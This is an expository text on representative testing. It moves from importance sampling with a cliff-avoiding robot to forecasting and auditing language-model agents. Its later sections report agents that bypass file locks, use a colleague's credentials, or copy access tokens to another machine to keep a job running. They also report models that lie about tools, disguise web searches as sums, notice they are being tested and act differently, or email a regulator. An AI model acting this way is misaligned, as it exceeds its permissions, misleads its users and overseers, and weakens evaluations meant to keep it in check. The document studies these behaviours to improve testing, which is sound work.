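A tester who concentrates on hard cases can no longer read the failure rate in use straight off her results. Importance sampling, which Zhao and colleagues mention as a way to correct for this, gives each result a weight. Let q(x) be the share of tests she gives to scenario x, whose share of use is again Op(x). If she draws n scenarios from q, and I(x) is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, her estimate of the failure rate in use is

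(1/n) × the sum, over the n tests, of I(x) × Op(x)/q(x).

If a tester runs a scenario 50 times as often as it occurs, she counts each failure in it as one fiftieth of a failure. The two factors cancel, so on average the estimate equals the true failure rate. This works only if q(x), the probability of testing scenario x, is above zero for every scenario in which the system might fail.

Suppose the toy robot works in a library where one cliff in 100 is a curved gallery, and it falls at three galleries in ten and never anywhere else. Its true failure rate is 0.003 per encounter. The engineer gives half of her 200 tests to galleries, so each fall there has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If she sees 30 falls, as she should on average, her estimate is

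30 × 0.02/200 = 0.003.

At a minute each, the tests take three hours and 20 minutes. To get an equally precise estimate from ordinary use, she would need about 11,700 encounters, or 489 mornings with 24 encounters each. She can also reuse the results for another building by changing the weights, as long as the robot's failure rate at each kind of cliff stays the same.

But the saving depends on the robot never falling at ordinary cliffs, and the tests are weak evidence of that. A hundred encounters there without a fall are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of almost 3 per cent. Since ordinary cliffs make up 99 per cent of use, a failure rate that high would make the overall rate about ten times her estimate. A single fall in those hundred encounters would have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and would raise her estimate from 0.003 to about 0.013. She needs either another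 reason to trust the robot at ordinary cliffs, such as the geometry of its wheels, or many more tests there.

The method also saves less when failures are spread over common and rare cases. In the office with three kinds of cliff, much of the risk came from wide stairwells, which made up 98 per cent of encounters. Even the best possible division of tests among the three kinds would reduce the number needed by only about 43 per cent.

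The engineer may have the weights wrong. If galleries make up 2% of the library's cliffs instead of 1%, the true failure rate is twice her estimate, however many tests she runs. She can count the galleries on a floor plan, but she would find it harder to estimate how often someone will bump into the robot beside one.

A tester who uses a simulator to choose hard cases will rarely select a dangerous case that the simulator wrongly rates as easy. Most sets of tests will then miss the failure and give an estimate of the failure rate that is too low, while an occasional set will catch it and give one that is far too high. If she leaves out the supposedly easy cases altogether, no weighting can account for their failures.

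### From the robot's morning to a list of tests

The round between the lift and the far office, with invented numbers, shows how an engineer might combine these methods. She starts with the written mission, which requires the robot to detect the stairwell, stop, get round it, keep track of its position, and adjust its speed and its pole. She also knows from the timetable that the battery will be low by late morning, which will weaken the motors and slow the robot. But the mission contains only what its author put in, and it doesn't mention people.

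So the tester widens the mission into a domain by adding people walking about and letting the robot approach the edge at any angle, since it may have to swerve round somebody first. She leaves out wet floors because the cleaners come at night. None of her later tests will cover a spilled drink, so she records dry floors as an assumption.

She already has the failure boundary at full speed, 52 degrees from head-on on carpet and 45 on boards, so next she simulates approaches at half speed. The robot then pulls in its pole, and the limits drop to 39 and 35 degrees. She can check the last figure with the formula from the earlier boundary search. The sensor is now 22 centimetres ahead of the rear axle, the robot needs eight centimetres to stop, and each rear wheel is 20 centimetres from the centre line, so

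tan θ = (22 − 8)/20 = 0.7,

which gives 35 degrees. Driving slowly is more dangerous than driving fast, and the robot drives slowly at the end of every morning. If she had tested the cliff avoidance alone, on a full battery, she might never have tried it at half speed. These simulations can still be wrong about how far the wheels slide.

She then simulates 1,000 whole mornings, with about 24,000 encounters, to see which angles occur. Most are between 10 and 20 degrees, but in 60 cases the robot has just swerved round someone and meets the edge at half speed and an angle of 35 to 45 degrees. It falls in all 60 cases, or about once every 17 mornings. She changes the software to keep the sensor at least 28 centimetres ahead of the axle, which raises the half-speed limit on boards to 45 degrees. When she runs the mornings again, the robot does not fall. This result depends on how she made the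 simulated people walk.

Only then does she draw up her list of tests for the real robot.

| Test | Amount | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Approach a straight edge on boards at 40 degrees, at both speeds, with a full and a low battery | 40 runs | A fault that causes a fall once in 20 runs has a 13 per cent chance of staying hidden |
| Approach at 50 degrees on boards, over a two-centimetre step instead of a stairwell, to see whether the robot goes over as predicted | 10 runs | Curved edges |
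| Approach at random angles below 40 degrees, with random floors, speeds and battery levels | 20 runs | Most combinations of these conditions |
| Have someone step in front of the robot two metres before the edge | 20 runs | Other interruptions, such as a door opening |
| Complete the whole morning round | 5 mornings | A fault that spoils one morning in three has a 13 per cent chance of staying hidden |

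At a minute per run, the first four tests take an hour and a half. The five mornings are meant to catch problems such as the robot turning back and forth in front of the stairwell. If the owner also wants a failure rate, the engineer has to run many more mornings or weight her results by type of encounter.

When a whole mission fails, a tester goes back to short tests to find out why. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes software that would automate this process for drones. In the paper's example, a drone searching a forested canyon loses sight of a missing person near dense trees, just as the wind gusts and the drone's satellite signal weakens. A language model would suggest the next simulations, such as ones with stronger gusts or an earlier loss of signal, for a developer to review.

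Agrawal and colleagues present an early design with no test results yet, but they identify a problem that anyone who combines these methods will face. With a limited budget, a tester has to decide whether to explore new conditions, isolate the cause of a known failure, or stop testing because the evidence is sufficient. Agrawal and colleagues don't give a rule for choosing.

### Two objections

The first objection is that breaking a mission into parts can lose the interactions between them. The engineer's list includes a person stepping in front of the robot because her simulated mornings had people in them. If she hadn't thought of people, she would have tested swerving and cliff avoidance separately, and both would have passed. The Department of Defense warns of subsystems that seem to work well separately but not together, and accepts that even integration tests won't reveal every emergent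 behaviour.

Starting with small tests also delays the first whole mission until design changes are expensive. A team can reduce this problem by running crude simulated missions from the beginning, alongside the component tests. Alice, the driverless van that got stuck in a sharp turn, might have shown its fault in a fairly simple simulation, provided the planner, the steering controller and the obstacle avoidance were all running. A crude simulation wouldn't have helped with Lunar Trailblazer, whose engineers needed to see which way the real solar panels turned.

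The other objection is that the process depends on guesses about how the system will be used. The mission determines which conditions the engineer simulates, the simulations determine which tests she runs, and the profile determines how much each failure counts. If the cleaners start coming in the morning, all of these steps will have left out wet floors.

This is a serious problem, but someone who relies on missions alone has to make the same guesses, usually without writing them down. The owner can check a written assumption. For example, the robot can log its approach angles and how often its wheels slip, and the engineer can compare these logs with what she expected. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their cars on the road, which should help them correct their assumptions, though too late for anyone already hurt by a wrong one.

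## Representative tasks in the testing of language-model agents

A language-model agent reads a request, takes actions such as running code or searching the web, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Its behaviours include fixing bugs and refusing harmful requests. Its mission is the whole job a user gives it, such as adding a feature to an online shop. A tester can check whether the agent fixes a bug in a small isolated task or as part of such a job, or can vary the conditions until the agent fails.

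Developers of these agents have an advantage over the engineer with the toy robot because they can draw tests from records of real conversations. But a language model, unlike the toy robot, can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may then behave differently.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Many coding benchmarks give an agent a real problem from an open-source project, then run the automated tests written by the person who originally fixed it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, used 18 such problems in a small experiment described in its *Research Update* (2025). The problems had taken people 1.3 hours each on average. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38 per cent of its attempts.

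METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that the project could have accepted as is. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a passing solution, about a third of the time the original work took.

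The sample was tiny, both projects had unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a better experiment. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

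The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore scaled its results so that 68 per cent approval counted as a perfect score. Even so, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

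This doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR accepts that later ones might do better.

The problems came from real projects, so the tasks were fairly representative, but the measure of success was not representative because it covered only what the code did, not whether anyone could maintain it. The Navy's planners included measures of success in their reference mission for this reason. A benchmark that takes only its tasks from real work represents only part of a mission.

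Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write these tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR's maintainers found this in only one of the 27 problems they checked.

Another approach is to build tasks from companies' requirements. *AlphaEval* (2026) does this with 94 tasks, on which the best agent averaged 64.41. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a buyer would still need to know what score is good enough for her job.

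### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI reports safety results on its Production Benchmarks, which use difficult examples from real conversations. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a safety report on one of OpenAI's models, explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Such tests can show whether a new model handles those cases better, but not how often it will fail in use.

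In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. They pick users' messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real replies.

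This is close to drawing the toy robot's encounters at random from its operational profile, except that the profile comes from the previous model's users. The profile is also incomplete, because the sample excludes business customers, conversations with attachments, users who haven't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

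| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most convincing because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes, although they had revised their method after the model's release. They made the other forecasts in retrospect. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

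Williams and colleagues also compared replaying conversations with simpler methods. Among types of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replaying conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, replaying was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed most, which is useful, though a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

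The researchers thought users might behave differently with a new model, and tested how much this mattered. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and still got different rates from those in real use. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real service. Changes in the conversations alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

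Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat for three recent models were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates of misaligned behaviour. However, the errors were about 37 times larger for the categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which represent agents' work poorly.

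### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

OpenAI says its method can't measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. People send language models billions of queries a day, so failures far rarer than that will still happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict them from a small set of tests in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

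A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer in testing may have a small chance of getting a harmful one later. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Testers can use it, like the gap between the toy robot's wheel and the edge, to measure how close a successful test came to failure.

The tester estimates this probability for each query and looks at how the highest values grow as she includes more queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

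−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ,

where c and k are positive constants. They find the constants by fitting a line to the ten highest values in the test, after transforming them so that this relationship becomes a straight line.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 queries. One in 100 has at least a 1 in 10⁸ chance of eliciting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has halved the exponent, from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will fall to 2 at 10,000 queries and to 1 at 100,000. The tester has probably seen no harmful answers, but she should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce one about one time in ten.

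A tester could not find a probability of 1 in 10⁸ by asking the same question repeatedly. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose a specific harmful answer and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigned to each successive piece of text. This method is quick, but it misses harmful answers worded differently. In a smaller experiment, they submitted each query 100 or 500 times and counted useful instructions of any wording. The forecasts remained fairly accurate.

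Forecasts about misuse that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. That is a wide margin, but such a forecast could still warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear soon after release.

Many small risks can also add up. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ and users send n queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

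1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query, the chance that it occurs at least once is about 10 per cent over 100,000 queries and 63 per cent over a million.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate, with less computation, how often a model gives harmful answers to a single query. The researchers sampled answers from a version of the model they had altered to give harmful answers more often.

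Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. They used queries written by another language model, and never forecast a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the test. They also warn that attackers may change their queries in response to the model's answers.

### What typical use leaves out

Someone who wants to misuse a model tries different wordings until one works, rather than sending a random sample of queries, and then reuses that wording or shares it. A kind of query that was almost absent from last month's conversations can therefore become common, and the rule for carrying a failure rate to a new mission then gives only a useless bound.

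Severe failures matter even if they are rare. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it, but the failure would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations. OpenAI therefore continues to use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and other tests aimed at rare, serious risks.

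Developers also test dangerous capabilities directly, even if users seldom ask for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a safety report on a coding model, contains good arguments both for representative tests and against relying on them. OpenAI considers its tests of ordinary chat a poor guide to this model's risks, because it won't offer the model for general chat. But it treats the model as highly capable in biology and applies extra safeguards, although few coding jobs involve biology. Helping one user make a biological weapon could do more harm than giving a great many users code that doesn't work.

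Like NIST's tests of rescue robots, these tests measure a skill apart from any mission, but here the developer hopes the system will fail. If a robot performs badly because its operator hasn't practised, the result may be a lost sale. The testers' effort matters more with a model, which may seem safer than it is if it performs badly because nobody asked it in the right way.

### Models that recognise a test

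The toy robot stops at an edge the same way in a laboratory as in an office. But a language model reads whatever the tester gives it and may detect something odd. In one test, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 wrote that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

The speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model they saw voice suspicion, without prompting, that it was being tested. It did so in perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of cases. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models voiced suspicion about a fifth of the time in later tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did so in more than a quarter of one set of tests for scheming, but hardly ever in real conversations. These tests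 differed too much for the figures to establish a trend.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly, it classified nearly all the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of both real and replayed conversations. The model could therefore tell the difference when asked, but this doesn't show that it was thinking about it during the tests. OpenAI says on its alignment research site that awareness of a test has already influenced the results of some evaluations.

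If a language model refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test, the refusal is poor evidence of what it will do for a user. This reason for realism hardly applies to robots. The suspicion matters less if it would also arise in use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicions caused by the task from those caused by the test environment. If users do make strange requests, such a request may make a model equally suspicious in testing and in use. A fake file that no user would have is more misleading. To separate the two causes, AISI collected real coding sessions from its own staff for comparison.

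Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make artificial tests more realistic. In these tests, one model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. The researchers had this first model revise each message until it looked more like one from real use. They then showed the tested model a transcript from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test 50 per cent of the time. With the revisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test in 26 per cent of comparisons, up from 10 per cent. GPT-5.5 chose it in only 6 per cent, up from 1 per cent.

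GPT-5.5 behaved better overall when the tests were made more realistic. In contrived situations, it had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to contact. This combination didn't arise in the realistic tests. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic tests because it often complied with harmful requests that were part of routine work, though it had refused obviously harmful ones. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

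Ahlqvist and colleagues also used about the same amount of computation to run longer tests that explored several paths. The worst path showed worse behaviour than the realistic tests did, but was less realistic. A tester who wants to find as many failures as possible may prefer the longer tests, while one who suspects that the model is behaving well only because it is being tested has more reason to choose the realistic ones.

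### Putting a chosen situation into a real session

A tester can start with real work and then introduce the situation she wants to examine. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each at a natural point and had a language model play the user from there, steering the session towards one of three situations. In one, the agent needed to change a locked file. In another, the agent's own password or key failed while a colleague's was in a nearby file. In the third, the user only asked questions and never requested a change.

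The 900 tests used three recent models. A judge rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals (0.42 and 0.43) and the tests built from scratch as less realistic (0.29). The tested model seemed unsure whether it was in a test in only five of the 900, and no model stated outright that it was.

The unwanted action occurred in 1 to 94 per cent of sessions, depending on the situation and the model, with the situation mattering more. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most likely to bypass the lock, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use the colleague's credentials, and Kimi K3 was the most likely to treat a question as an instruction. When the project's instructions explicitly banned bypassing file locks, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so completely, but Kimi K3 sometimes continued.

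Replaying the 100 sessions without adding anything would probably not have given all three models a chance to borrow a colleague's password. But Lim and Neo chose the situations, so their percentages don't measure how often agents behave this way in use. To estimate that, a tester would have to know how often users' agents run into locked files or stray passwords. The tests also ran for at most three exchanges after the cut, so they would miss problems that take longer to develop.

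### The danger of real tools

The most realistic test of an agent would let it work on live systems, where it could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. Lim and Neo cite a case that OpenAI found while monitoring its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had asked the agent only to keep a job running, but when the job stalled, the agent copied access tokens to another machine to restart it. An agent tested on live systems could do the same.

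Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools when they replayed coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. They then showed a second model pairs of sessions, one real and one imitated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original session, the project's code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the second model chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

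The original session helps most when the new agent takes the same steps as the old one, because the imitator can repeat the recorded results. If the new agent acts quite differently, the imitator has to invent more of the results. The simulation may therefore be least reliable for new behaviour, which the developer most needs to know about before release.
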